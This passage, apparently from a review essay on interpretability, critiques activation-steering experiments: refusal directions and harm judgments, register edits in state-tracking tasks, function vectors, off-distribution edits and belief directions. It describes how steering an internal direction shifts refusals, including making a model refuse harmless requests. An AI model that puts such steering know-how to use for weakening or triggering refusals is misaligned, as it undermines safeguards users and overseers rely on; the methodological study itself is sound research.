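The result for harmful requests is more informative. If the refusal direction carried only a judgment of harm, adding it to a harmful request should leave the answer as "Certainly" or make that answer more likely. Instead, the model answers "No", as expected if the direction pushes it towards refusing words. This "No" is unlikely to mean that the model now considers the request harmless, because a direction that lowered the judgment of harm should make the model refuse less often in a chat, and this one makes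 it refuse more.

The model's "No" is also ambiguous. It might be a judgment that the request could not cause harm, or a refusal of the request. A reader raised this problem in an online discussion of the work and argued that "No" is not a real refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer the question.

The researchers replied that their "refusal rate" in this task is the rate of "No" answers. They had told the model to choose between two words so that the two directions would have opposite effects. They also described the name "refusal direction" as mainly functional. In their view, fine-tuning may teach a model to use certain words when it refuses, and the direction may work in a shallow way, by making those words more likely. They considered whether models have a higher-level concept of declining to answer an interesting question for further work.

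The reply makes the refusal direction look like a trigger, or a family of triggers for words with similar meanings. It also weakens the claim about judgment, because if the direction pushes towards one of the two permitted answers, that answer is a poor measure of the model's judgment. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between two words. The researchers expected the steered model to decline in some replies without addressing the question, and to still answer with something like "No" in others. If it declined in varied ways, the direction would look more directive than a mere push towards "No".

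### Using both answer codings

A better test would ask the question in two ways. In the first, as in the reply inversion task, "Certainly" means harmful and "No" means harmless. In the second, the model answers whether the request is safe, so the meanings are reversed. The table shows what strong versions of three edits would do.

| Request | What "No" means | No edit | Model judges it harmful | Push towards "Certainly" | Push towards "No" |
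|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | harmless | "No" | "Certainly" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Harmful | harmless | "Certainly" | "Certainly" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Harmless | harmful | "Certainly" | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Harmful | harmful | "No" | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |

With only the first coding, an edit towards a judgment of harm has the same effect as a push towards "Certainly", and with only the second, it has the same effect as a push towards "No". Comparing the two codings separates these explanations, because only an edit to the judgment changes which word it makes more likely when the coding changes.

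Zhao and colleagues used only the first coding. Ordinary chat partly makes up for the lack of the second, because a judgment of harm in chat favours refusing words. However, chat differs from a yes-or-no question in many other ways, including the length of the reply and whether the model is deciding to help at all. The second coding would keep the question and the two permitted words nearly the same.

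Both codings also make it possible to measure a mixture. A refusal direction could raise the judgment of harm slightly and the probability of "No" a great deal. Let *J* be the amount by which steering raises the log odds of the "harmful" answer through the judgment, and *W* the amount by which it raises the log odds of "No" directly. If the two effects add up and are the same size under both codings, the total changes in the log odds of the "harmful" answer are

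$$\Delta_1 = J - W \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_2 = J + W$$

where Δ₁ belongs to the first coding and Δ₂ to the second. Solving for the two effects gives

$$J = \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad W = \frac{\Delta_2 - \Delta_1}{2}$$

Suppose a harmless request starts with log odds of −3 for "harmful" under both codings, and the refusal direction has *J* = 2 and *W* = 4. Under the first coding, the log odds fall to −5, which makes "No" even more likely, so the judgment seems unaffected. Under the second, they rise to +3 and the answer changes from "Certainly" to "No", so the judgment seems to have reversed. Neither change alone accurately measures the effect on the judgment, but the average of −2 and +6 recovers *J* = 2.

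The assumption that the effects add up could fail, especially with strong steering, and a model may follow one coding more reliably than the other. A researcher can check for the second problem by measuring how accurately the unsteered model answers under each coding. Using answer words unrelated to refusing, such as the names of two colours, would also help. If the refusal direction still shifted the answer towards whichever colour meant "harmful", it would be affecting more than the model's use of refusing words. If the model declined to answer instead of naming a colour, the direction would be acting on the response as a whole.

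### Revealing the coding afterwards

With a language model, the experimenter can reproduce the wait between checkerboard and targets by giving the request first and explaining only afterwards which word means harmful. This separation is even cleaner than in the monkey experiment, because the model's activations at the last token of the request cannot depend on a later explanation. A monkey might guess the rule before it appears, and an unrecorded brain area might prepare both movements.

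The reply inversion prompt already puts the question after the request, so an activation at the end of the request can't contain a plan to say "Certainly" to indicate that the request is harmful. It could still contain the model's usual disposition to refuse, because the prompt hasn't yet mentioned a question. Starting the prompt with a statement that the task is only to classify requests, and that the answer words will come later, should weaken that disposition. If activations at the end of the request still separated harmful from harmless requests, and steering there still changed the answer appropriately under both codings, the direction would be hard to explain as a plan for a particular reply.

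### Directions from different positions

Even with both codings, a comparison between Zhao and colleagues' two directions could not rule out an effect of token position, because the directions come from different positions. The model computes the first word of the reply from the activation at the end of the prompt, so a vector taken there may well contain information about the coming words, whatever property the researcher uses to choose the examples. At the end of the request, the model has not yet processed the rest of the prompt, and more of the activation may concern the request itself. Position could also account for some of the low cosine similarity, since one vector comes from the user's words and the other from a fixed part of the chat format.

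To rule this out, a researcher could compute both directions at both positions and use the crossed cases to keep harm and refusal apart. Let μ with the subscripts H and N stand for average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and let R and A stand for refused and answered ones. At a single position, the two directions would be

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HR} - \mu_{NR}) + (\mu_{HA} - \mu_{NA})\right]$$

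$$v_{\text{refusal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HR} - \mu_{HA}) + (\mu_{NR} - \mu_{NA})\right]$$

The first formula compares harmful with harmless requests that received the same response. The second compares refused with answered requests of the same harmfulness. In a version of the two-unit network where *j* and *d* can vary independently, the four averages for (*j*, *d*) are (1, 2) for HR, (1, 0) for HA, (0, 2) for NR and (0, 0) for NA. The formulas then give (1, 0) and (0, 2), each isolating one unit, whereas subtracting NA from HR gives (1, 2), which mixes the two.

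In a real model, some crossed cases will be requests that the model misjudged. These belong in a different group, and including them will mix some of the judgment into the refusal direction calculated with the formulas. As a partial check, the researcher can ask the model the reply inversion question about each request under both codings before computing the averages, and keep only the requests that it classifies correctly both times.

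If harm and refusal directions from the same position still had different effects under both codings, position could not explain the difference. If instead every direction from the end of the request changed the judgment, and every direction from the end of the prompt favoured particular words, the names "harmfulness" and "refusal" would be misleading, because the directions would differ largely in whether they came from an early or late stage of the same computation.

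## Does later computation use the edited value?

Response remapping tests an edit by changing how the model reports a judgment. A stricter test changes what the model must infer from that judgment. Suppose a network tracks a light that is off. An experimenter edits the network's internal state from "off" to "on", and the network then reads one more instruction and reports whether the light is on. The report should be "on" if the instruction is "leave it" and "off" if the instruction is "toggle", even though the experimenter wrote "on".

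| Next instruction | No edit | State edited to "on" | Push towards saying "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave it | "off" | "on" | "on" |
| toggle | "on" | "off" | "on" |

An edit that only pushes the model towards one answer cannot produce both "on" and "off". The edit passes the test only if later layers apply the instruction to the new value. To run the test, the experimenter has to know the rule that leads from one state to the next.

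### Register edits

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this test on language models with a task that has a known rule. The model reads a list of moves and writes down the state after each one. It can work out the visible part of the state by counting how often each move has occurred. The remaining part is a single hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to follow them one by one.

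The researchers used two such systems, called $D_8$ and $Q_8$. $D_8$ describes the positions of a square card. If the card starts with a marked corner at the top left, and is turned a quarter-turn clockwise and then flipped from left to right, the marked corner ends up back at the top left. If the flip comes first, the corner ends up at the bottom right. The visible part of the state is the same in both cases, because the card has had one turn and one flip. The two positions differ by a half-turn, and the hidden bit records which one the card is in. $Q_8$ also has eight states and the same visible parts, but it updates the hidden bit differently. Two flips return the $D_8$ card to where it started, while the corresponding pair of moves in $Q_8$ reverses the hidden bit.

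Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out every intermediate state. In the test, they gave it a correct written record up to some point and edited the activation at the token for the current hidden bit, leaving the text as it was. This is a *register edit*, because it treats the activation like a computer's register, a small store for a value in current use. The edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + \Pi_U\,(\mu_{\tilde s} - \mu_s)$$

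Here $h$ is the activation at layer 12, $s$ is the current state, and $\tilde s$ is the same state with its hidden bit reversed. $\mu_s$ and $\mu_{\tilde s}$ are averages over other examples of the two states. $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a small subspace $U$, which the researchers estimated from the average differences between the two values of the hidden bit. They allowed $U$ up to 16 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, but one dimension was enough in $Q_8$ and two in $D_8$.

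Let $m \cdot s$ be the state that results from applying move $m$ to state $s$, let $b(s)$ be the hidden bit of $s$, and let $\hat b$ be the next hidden bit that the model predicts. *Register agreement* is how often the model continues from the edited state:

$$R = P\big[\hat b = b(m \cdot \tilde s)\big]$$

*Counterfactual update selectivity* subtracts how often it continues from the original state:

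$$\text{CUS} = P\big[\hat b = b(m \cdot \tilde s)\big] - P\big[\hat b = b(m \cdot s)\big]$$

Register agreement ($R$) was 0.80 in $Q_8$ and 0.91 in $D_8$. Edits with the same number of dimensions in random directions, or in directions outside $U$, gave agreement of about 0.02 because the model almost always continued from the original state. In both systems, reversing the current hidden bit always reverses the correct next bit. With only two possible answers, selectivity is therefore $2R - 1$, or about 0.60 in $Q_8$ and 0.83 in $D_8$.

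In $Q_8$, half of the moves reverse the hidden bit and half preserve it, so a fixed push towards the edited bit would be correct about half the time, well below 0.80. The *move swap* tests for such a push more directly. The experimenter keeps the edited state and replaces the upcoming move with one that should lead to the other hidden bit. The score is the share of predictions that fit the actual move minus the share that fit the alternative. A fixed push would produce the same prediction for both moves and score 0, but the model scored 0.57 in $Q_8$ and 0.68 in $D_8$.

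The inserted activation might also contain the next state, because the prompt lists all the moves before the written record begins. Shih and colleagues tested for this with a *conflicting continuation*. In the light example, they would take an "on" activation from a first run where the next instruction was "toggle" and insert it into a second run where the next instruction was "leave it". The model should then output "off" if the activation contained the answer from the first run, and "on" if it contained only the current state. In the actual task, the model applied the second run's move in 80% of cases in $Q_8$ and 90% in $D_8$, and otherwise gave the answer from the first run.

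The results were stronger in a second model, Mistral-7B, where agreement reached 0.93 and 0.94 and both control scores were between 0.84 and 0.89. When Qwen wrote its own record, agreement in $D_8$ stayed at 0.90, but in $Q_8$ it fell to 0.66, below the 0.70 the researchers had required in advance. The final answer followed the edited state 72% of the time in $Q_8$ and 85% in $D_8$. This persistence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model writes the first changed state as text and can work out the later ones from that text.

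Further experiments tested where later layers pick up the value by blocking *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between token positions. In $Q_8$, blocking attention at layer 22 from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next hidden bit reduced the selectivity from 0.595 to 0.035. Blocking attention to that position from the token for the visible part instead left the selectivity at 0.59. In $D_8$, the route was spread across more paths, and blocking four of them together removed about 69% of the selectivity.

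A probe would have missed the difference that training made, because the edited token is itself the hidden bit and a probe can read it there perfectly in any model, including the original Qwen and a version fine-tuned to give only final answers. After the same edit, those two models matched the edited state about half the time, which is chance. This doesn't show that they ignore the token, because they probably couldn't have computed the next hidden bit from an unedited state either. In $Q_8$, probes could barely detect that bit anywhere in either model.

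An edit that reversed the model's upcoming output would also pass all of these tests, because the hidden bit has only two values. It would be strange for an edit built from the natural difference between those values to do this, but testing a variable with more values would rule it out. For example, on a dial with settings from 0 to 5, an edit from 1 to 3 followed by "up one" should give 4 instead of 2, and reversal could not explain that result because 2 has no single opposite among six settings.

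A state can pass the test without being belief-like. A model might keep a count of the steps it still has to carry out. If an experimenter changed the count from three to five, it should fall to four after the next step. The count would then pass the test, although part of its function is to keep the model working. The register in the card task also passes, but it qualifies as descriptive because it helps the model only when it matches the effect of the moves so far. When an edit makes it mismatch, the model's later states are wrong.

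### Function vectors

Most steering directions have no known update rule to test them against. For one popular kind, the *function vector*, Shih and colleagues asked the weaker question of whether steering puts the model in a state it would naturally reach while doing the task.

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected *attention heads* on prompts that demonstrate a task. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer contains a few dozen. For translation into Spanish, the researchers wrote prompts with ten examples, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", followed by a new word. They also wrote a shuffled version of each prompt that paired the words wrongly, such as "dog → gato". They then copied each head's average output on the correct prompts into the shuffled prompts, and selected the heads that did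 most to restore the right answer.

Shih and colleagues first built a function vector for the hidden bit in $Q_8$. It produced the intended next bit in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the register edit. It was 2.19 times as long as the register edit and had a median cosine of 0.254 with it, so they conclude that it did not write directly to the register. But its component along the register edit was still roughly 2.19 × 0.254, or 0.56, times the length of the edit, which may be enough to flip a variable with two values. Steering with the function vector after subtracting this component would show whether the rest of it contributes anything.

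The main comparison used one ordinary language task and one layer per model. Qwen2.5-7B converted verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English into Spanish. On 64 new shuffled prompts per model, the researchers measured how much each intervention raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they copied in the final token's activation from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. This gave the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models, and its average effect is set to 1 in the table.

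| Intervention at the final token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector reduced to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, at the same size | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector, at the same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
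| Random direction, at the same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The "natural change" is the difference between the activations for the correct and the shuffled prompt at that layer. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They had almost no effect when scaled down to the length of a natural change. Copying in the natural activation at that one layer also had almost no effect.

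So steering did not work by recreating the natural activation at that layer, though it may have recreated one at a later layer. The researchers added the function vector at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, before the layers containing the heads that supply it. At that point, the final token of a correct prompt may not yet contain the task information that those heads add. There would then be no natural task state to copy, and the natural change would be small for the same reason. A fairer test would copy the activation just after those heads and add the function vector there too. The task state might also be spread over many token positions, in which case replacing the activation at the last one would not be enough.

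The last four rows of the table show why experimenters need control directions of equal size. In Llama, only the function vector for the correct task had a clearly positive effect. In Qwen, another task's vector and two directions built from natural changes worked at least as well as the past-tense vector. A researcher who tested only the past-tense vector in Qwen might have concluded that it represents the past tense. Perhaps any large edit of a suitable kind makes Qwen rely less on the wrongly paired examples, which would help it give the right verb whatever the vector represents. A random direction of the same size had a smaller effect, so size alone does not explain the result. The models also differed in task, layer and strength, so the contrast may not reflect a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

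Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vectors promote the correct answer regardless of which label stands for it. They assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels, much as reply inversion changes which word means harmful. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. A vector that promoted the correct answer should have raised the log odds of whichever label was correct. In Qwen, steering lowered the first label's log odds by about 1.4 when it was correct and by about 0.8 when it was wrong. In Llama, steering hardly changed the first label's log odds when it was correct and raised them by about 0.5 when it was wrong. In both models, part of the effect depended on the literal label, and the part that depended on correctness worked against the correct label.

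In a further experiment, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, so they found no sign that the model quickly turned it into a lasting state of its own. A genuine register might well behave the same way. In $Q_8$, the researchers edited the register at layer 12, but most of the edit's effect passed through attention at layer 22. Subtracting the edit between those layers would presumably have restored the original answer.

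Function vectors also carry the format of the examples they come from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, followed by the word "salty". A function vector for antonyms built from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One built from French examples instead raised the probability of the first tokens of French words for "sweet", and one built from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. A vector that represented only the relation "opposite of" would have the same effect whatever the format of the examples.

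Opiełka and colleagues then chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. In all four models tested, none of the five heads that ranked highest for this similarity were among the five with the largest effect on answers. Vectors that were more stable across formats generally had weaker effects, so choosing the vector that steers best would have meant choosing one that mixes the relation with a way of writing the answer.

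### Large pushes and hidden routes

A large push can move an activation outside the range the network actually produces, and training shapes the later layers only for activations within that range. Patching can do the same, even when every value it combines comes from a natural activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Replacing the first number of (0, 1) with the first number of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this kind of patching eventually leaves the natural region, for almost any shape that region could have. They also found that edits along a difference of means moved activations away from the natural distribution in a real model.

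The departure from ordinary activations is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it triggers a computation that ordinary inputs never use and that happens to give the expected answer. Register edits carry this risk too, because the edited bit disagrees with the printed one. The conflicting continuation reduces the worry, because the researchers inserted an activation that the model had produced for the state in question, and it worked as well as the edit built from averages. The function vectors had no comparable success with natural activations.

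The distance between an edited activation and natural ones does not reliably identify the misleading cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden routes to four language models. These routes were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an edit, so the researchers knew which successful edits depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation identified those edits with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. A more successful method forces each unit in the later layers back into its natural range and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. Its AUROC was at least 0.82 in every model when the hidden route drove individual units out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of units was unnatural.

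In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits of one kind did. The researchers had optimised these edits without letting them use the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. A vector 77 times the natural size is therefore suspicious, but its size alone does not show that it works by an unnatural route. Running Liu and Chen's check on the function vectors would give more direct evidence.

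### Whether networks undo small pushes

Function vectors of natural size might also have failed because later layers cancelled them. For example, if later layers cancel the first 5 units of any edit, an edit of 3 units has no effect, while an edit of 30 units keeps most of its effect. An edit of natural size could therefore fail even if its direction belonged to a state that the model uses.

Networks make corrections of roughly this kind. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of the seven model families examined, a layer often partly reverses what the previous layer has just added. When the researchers amplified the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, but its ability to correct began to weaken once the contribution was more than twice its normal size. They suggest that steering may need such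 large pushes partly to overcome this correction. However, the next layer reverses some directions almost completely and strengthens others.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, describe the same tendency in terms of basins. Layers pull a slightly displaced activation back towards its own basin, and steering works by moving it into another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a single strong enough push at the first token of a reply made the model refuse a harmless request, and activations at later tokens then fell in the refusal basin too. The researchers also steered a model from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. This produced Chinese tokens 69.1% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best fixed strength, a small gain in the predicted direction.

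If correction cancelled every small push equally, natural-sized steering would be a useless test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that it favours some directions. They pushed activations along directions for concepts such as gender or wealth, and along mixtures of two such directions. For pushes $x$ and $y$ along two concepts, scaled so that a push of 1 along either alone is just enough to cause a set disturbance in later layers, mixtures that cause the same disturbance satisfy

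$$|x|^p + |y|^p = 1$$

If only the overall length of the push mattered, $p$ would be 2. It was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for directions built from contrasting texts. With $p = 2.3$, an equal mixture has to be about 5% longer than a push along one concept to have the same effect. Pushes along meaningful directions therefore seem to affect later computation slightly more, but small pushes of every kind had limited effects.

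The function vector results can be explained without correction. If a vector's effect were proportional to its length, reducing Qwen's vector by a factor of 77 would reduce its effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, and the measured effect was 0.017 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.035). These small effects are too uncertain to rule correction out. Testing several intermediate strengths would be more informative, because the effect should show a threshold if there is correction and follow a straight line if it is proportional to length.

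Correction towards natural activations also cannot easily explain why copying the correct prompt's activation at one layer failed. That activation is already natural, so in the landscape picture it should be inside a basin. Later layers could still override it with information from the shuffled examples at earlier positions, which the researchers left in place. The register edits worked at natural size, so any correction in those models did not cancel a change to a state they use. But those models had been fine-tuned to write and reuse each state, and a judgment that a model never writes down may be harder to edit.

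### Judgments without a known update rule

Nobody can write down how "this request is harmful" should change with each possible next sentence, whereas the rules of $D_8$ specify each change for the card. Logic does provide a partial rule: if a model stops judging a premise to be true, it should become less confident of claims the premise supports and more confident of claims the premise contradicts.

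Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this in Llama2-13b. One of their examples gives the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, then an answer about when New York's days are shortest. The researchers moved the activations for the premises towards "false" along a truth direction, by the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The probability of answers the premises supported, such as "December", fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers they contradicted, such as "June", rose.

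The two kinds of answer serve the same purpose as the move swap. If the edit had simply carried forward and made every later statement look false, both probabilities would have fallen. But Schouten and colleagues read the probabilities from the same truth direction they edited, so the experiment shows an effect on a later internal state and doesn't test whether the edit changes what the model says. They also applied the edit across layers 8 to 14, so the total change may have exceeded one natural difference. The readings are also noisy. In the smaller Llama2-7b, for probes trained on statements without premises, a premise of random characters often changed the reading about as much as the real premise did.

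An experimenter could use simple logical questions to build a similar test for harm. Suppose a model classifies requests A and B as harmless, and an edit makes it classify A as harmful.

| Question | No edit | A judged harmful | Push towards "yes" | Push towards "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is at least one of them harmful? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Are both of them harmful? | no | no | yes | no |
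| Are both of them harmless? | yes | no | yes | no |

Neither push produces the pattern in the third column. To produce it, the model would have to combine its edited judgment of A with its unedited judgment of B in the way each question requires. As with the answer codings for harm, the experimenter should reveal the question only after the requests. New evidence provides another partial rule, because how a belief responds to evidence should depend on how strongly the model held it.

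When even a partial rule is unavailable, a researcher can compare states by their consequences. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) record an activation before choosing what the model must do with it, such as answer a query, make a comparison, invert a relation or combine two steps. They count two states as equivalent if the model's responses to all of these operations have nearly the same probabilities. For instance, two states of a computer program might both lead the model to answer 5 when asked for a current value, but lead to different answers after the next instruction. The method would treat them as different states even if nobody had labelled what they represent.

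Ma and colleagues then asked whether the operations use one shared internal code or separate ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, a shared code described the responses more compactly than the alternatives, at about the same accuracy. Copying it from one run into another produced the intended change 91% of the time, compared with 72% for codes specific to each operation. They also tested the method on 16 small networks with known wiring, and it identified the wiring correctly in 14. It wrongly reported a shared code in one of the 12 networks that had none, an error rate of 8.3%, above the researchers' 5% limit. All of their tasks were highly structured, involving relations, programs and proofs, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a judgment such as harm in open conversation.

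The choice of operations also limits what such a comparison can show. If every operation ended in a decision to help or refuse, a disposition to refuse could explain all the results and be mistaken for a shared judgment. The comparison would also need operations where the disposition and the judgment lead to different responses, such as explaining which detail would have to change to make a request harmless.

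## Steering one answer and measuring another

If a model really holds a judgment, the judgment should also affect its answers to questions unlike the one that revealed it. In *cross-question steering*, a researcher tests this by finding a direction with one question, steering the model along it, and measuring the answer to a different question. For instance, Kwon could have steered along the direction for a sender's wish and then asked the model what the sender wanted.

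If the direction carries a belief, steering should change every answer that depends on the belief, each in the way the belief implies. If it is a trigger, steering should change only one response or push all the answers the same way. Suppose a woman is holding a gate open with a lever and should let go only after she sees a traveller cross, but the traveller crosses out of her sight. The table shows how strong edits would change a model's answers about her.

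| Question | No edit | Judgment edited to "she saw the crossing" | Push towards "yes" | Push towards releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did she see the traveller cross? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Is she unsure whether the traveller crossed? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Should she release the lever? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Should she keep holding it? | yes | no | yes | no |

With only the first and third questions, an edited judgment looks the same as a push towards "yes", so questions that share their answer words can make a trigger look like a belief. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about social norms to find steering directions, then reassigned the answer letters. Under all five reassignments, steering favoured the old letter more than the old meaning. On a dataset of moral judgments, it followed the meaning more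 than the letter.

Another precaution is to steer along a direction that leaves the immediate output unchanged. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes that a belief state includes a prediction of the next token, and that this prediction alone could produce a steering effect. The researchers therefore also steered along a direction that preserves the prediction, and this still had a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

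### The lever task

In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) applied cross-question steering to four vision-language models. Their task, Relay Chain, takes place on an 11-by-11 grid. Two agents each hold a lever that opens one gate, and a traveller has to pass both gates to reach a goal. The model sees four to eight still frames and answers questions about one of the agents, who can see five cells in any direction.

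Each scenario has two layouts, one where the lever-holder can see the crossing and one where they can't. In some scenarios the traveller never crosses. The correct answers about a lever-holder are as follows:

| Scenario | Belief: does the agent see a crossing? | Knowledge: can the agent tell whether one happened? | Action: should the agent release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, in view | yes | yes | yes |
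| Crossing, out of view | no | no | no |
| No crossing, in view | no | yes | no |
| No crossing, out of view | no | no | no |

To find a belief direction, the researchers showed the model each scenario with a true statement about what the agent saw, and again with the statement's negation. They trained linear probes on the attention heads to tell the two apart, with 78–94% accuracy depending on the model. They then steered the 56 most accurate heads by ten standard deviations either way (α = +10 or −10) and asked one of the three questions. They found directions for knowledge and action in the same way.

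Their main measure starts from the gap in accuracy between the two layouts. For a direction found with question *A* and an answer to question *B*, the *gap shift* is

$$M_{A,B} = g_B(+10) - g_B(-10), \qquad g_B(\alpha) = \text{acc}_B^{\text{in view}}(\alpha) - \text{acc}_B^{\text{out of view}}(\alpha)$$

Suppose accuracy is 60% in view and 70% out of view at −10, and 90% in view and 40% out of view at +10. The gap, in-view accuracy minus out-of-view accuracy, then rises from −10 to +50 points, a shift of 60 points.

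They also counted how many answers differed between the two steering directions. The table gives these figures for one lever-holder, with steering along the belief direction.

| Model | Belief answers changed | Knowledge answers changed | Action answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.3% | 29.2% | 0% |
| Gemma-4 | 33.3% | 29.9% | 4.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 41.0% | 40.3% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 31.9% | 29.9% | 5.6% |

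Majumdar and colleagues call this a routing failure. In their view, the models represent what a partner believes and use it to answer questions about the partner, but not to decide what to do.

They checked three other explanations. Adding a direction might be too weak an edit, so they removed it from the activations instead. The gap in belief answers shrank towards chance, but the gap in action answers barely changed. The prompt might be the problem, so they tried twelve versions, including step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and an explicit rule to release only after seeing the crossing. Only 5 of 192 results exceeded 50% accuracy in both layouts. Finally, the steering code might not work, so they tested it on questions about the number, shape and colour of objects in simple images, where it raised accuracy by up to 60 points.

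### An answer that may be too fixed to move

Before steering, all four models answered "don't release" for both lever-holders in every scenario. The paper's main text describes the unsteered action answers as mixed, but its detailed results show mixed answers only for the traveller. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answered correctly for one lever-holder in 30.6% of in-view scenarios at every steering strength. Always answering "don't release" would give the same score, because 44 of that lever-holder's 144 scenarios contain no crossing.

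As with the unchanged "No" in the reply inversion task, steering could have made "release" much more likely without changing the answer. Reporting the change in log odds would show whether this happened.

A more serious problem for the routing explanation is that steering along the direction found with the action question changed none of the action answers for this lever-holder in any of the four models. Because even that direction had no effect, the belief direction's failure is weak evidence about belief in particular. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the failure is informative because the belief and action directions overlap, with cosines of 0.28 to 0.57. But overlap with a direction that doesn't change the answer is no reason to expect an effect.

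A model could also use the belief correctly and still keep holding the lever. One of the twelve prompts set a penalty of 2 for releasing too early and 1 for holding on too long. If *p* is the probability that the traveller has crossed, the expected penalty is 2(1 − *p*) for releasing and *p* for holding, so releasing is better only when *p* is above 2/3. An edit that raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.6 could therefore change the model's answer about the crossing from "no" to "yes" while the model correctly kept holding the lever. Varying the penalties would test this, much as varying the payoffs did for the umbrella.

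The traveller is a better test, because three of the models varied their answers about whether it should go or wait. Steering along the belief direction improved the accuracy of these answers by at most 4 points on average. But accuracy can stay the same even when the answers change a lot. When a gate is open, the traveller should go if it can see the gate and wait if it can't, so switching every answer from "wait" to "go" would leave accuracy at 50%.

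Across all agents, directions and training runs, the action answers stayed the same in 69 of 108 measurements. They moved towards the model's default answer in 27 and away from it in 12. Steering therefore affected some action answers, but mostly not in the way a changed belief should.

### What the probe was reading

It is also doubtful that the researchers were steering a belief about the partner. Their training data contain every scenario twice, once with a true statement and once with its negation. A state that recorded only whether the agent saw the crossing would be the same both times, so it couldn't distinguish the true statement from its negation better than chance. The probe has to detect whether the statement fits the scenario. The "belief direction" may therefore represent whether a statement is correct, whatever the statement is about.

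The test on simple images fits this reading. Steering Gemma-4 along the direction found with statements about shape raised its counting accuracy from 20% to 80%. The direction found with statements about number raised it only to 46%. If each direction represented its own property, the number direction should have helped more with counting.

The changes in the belief answers don't show whether steering made the model judge that the agent always saw the crossing or just pushed it towards answering "yes". In Gemma-4, moving from negative to positive steering raised accuracy by 33 points when the crossing was in view and lowered it by 33 points when it was out of view. Either effect would explain this result, and either would also produce more "yes" answers about knowledge. In InternVL2.5, the same steering moved the belief gap 31.9 points the other way, which is hard to explain if the steering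 direction represents "the agent saw it". Asking reversed questions during steering, such as whether the agent is unsure, would distinguish the two explanations.

Even without steering, the models' belief answers mostly followed the crossing itself rather than what the agent could see. They were correct 79–100% of the time when the crossing was in view, but only 2–31% when it was out of view. Their knowledge answers were more sensitive to the agent's view, so the models did have some information about what the agent could see. But if a model's answer is that the agent saw a hidden crossing, the model has not computed the belief that should guide the agent's use of the lever.

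### Belief directions that reach predictions about actions

An earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), had a different result. It used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The researchers found a direction that combines "Noor believes this statement" with "the statement is false", and asked the model what the character would do next.

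When the character had a false belief, steering along this direction raised the share of correct predictions about the character's action from 30% to 40% in Mistral-7B and from 48% to 57% in DeepSeek-7B. Steering along random directions gave 31% and 42%. A direction found with statements about belief therefore affected predictions about action, although the actions were the character's rather than the model's own.

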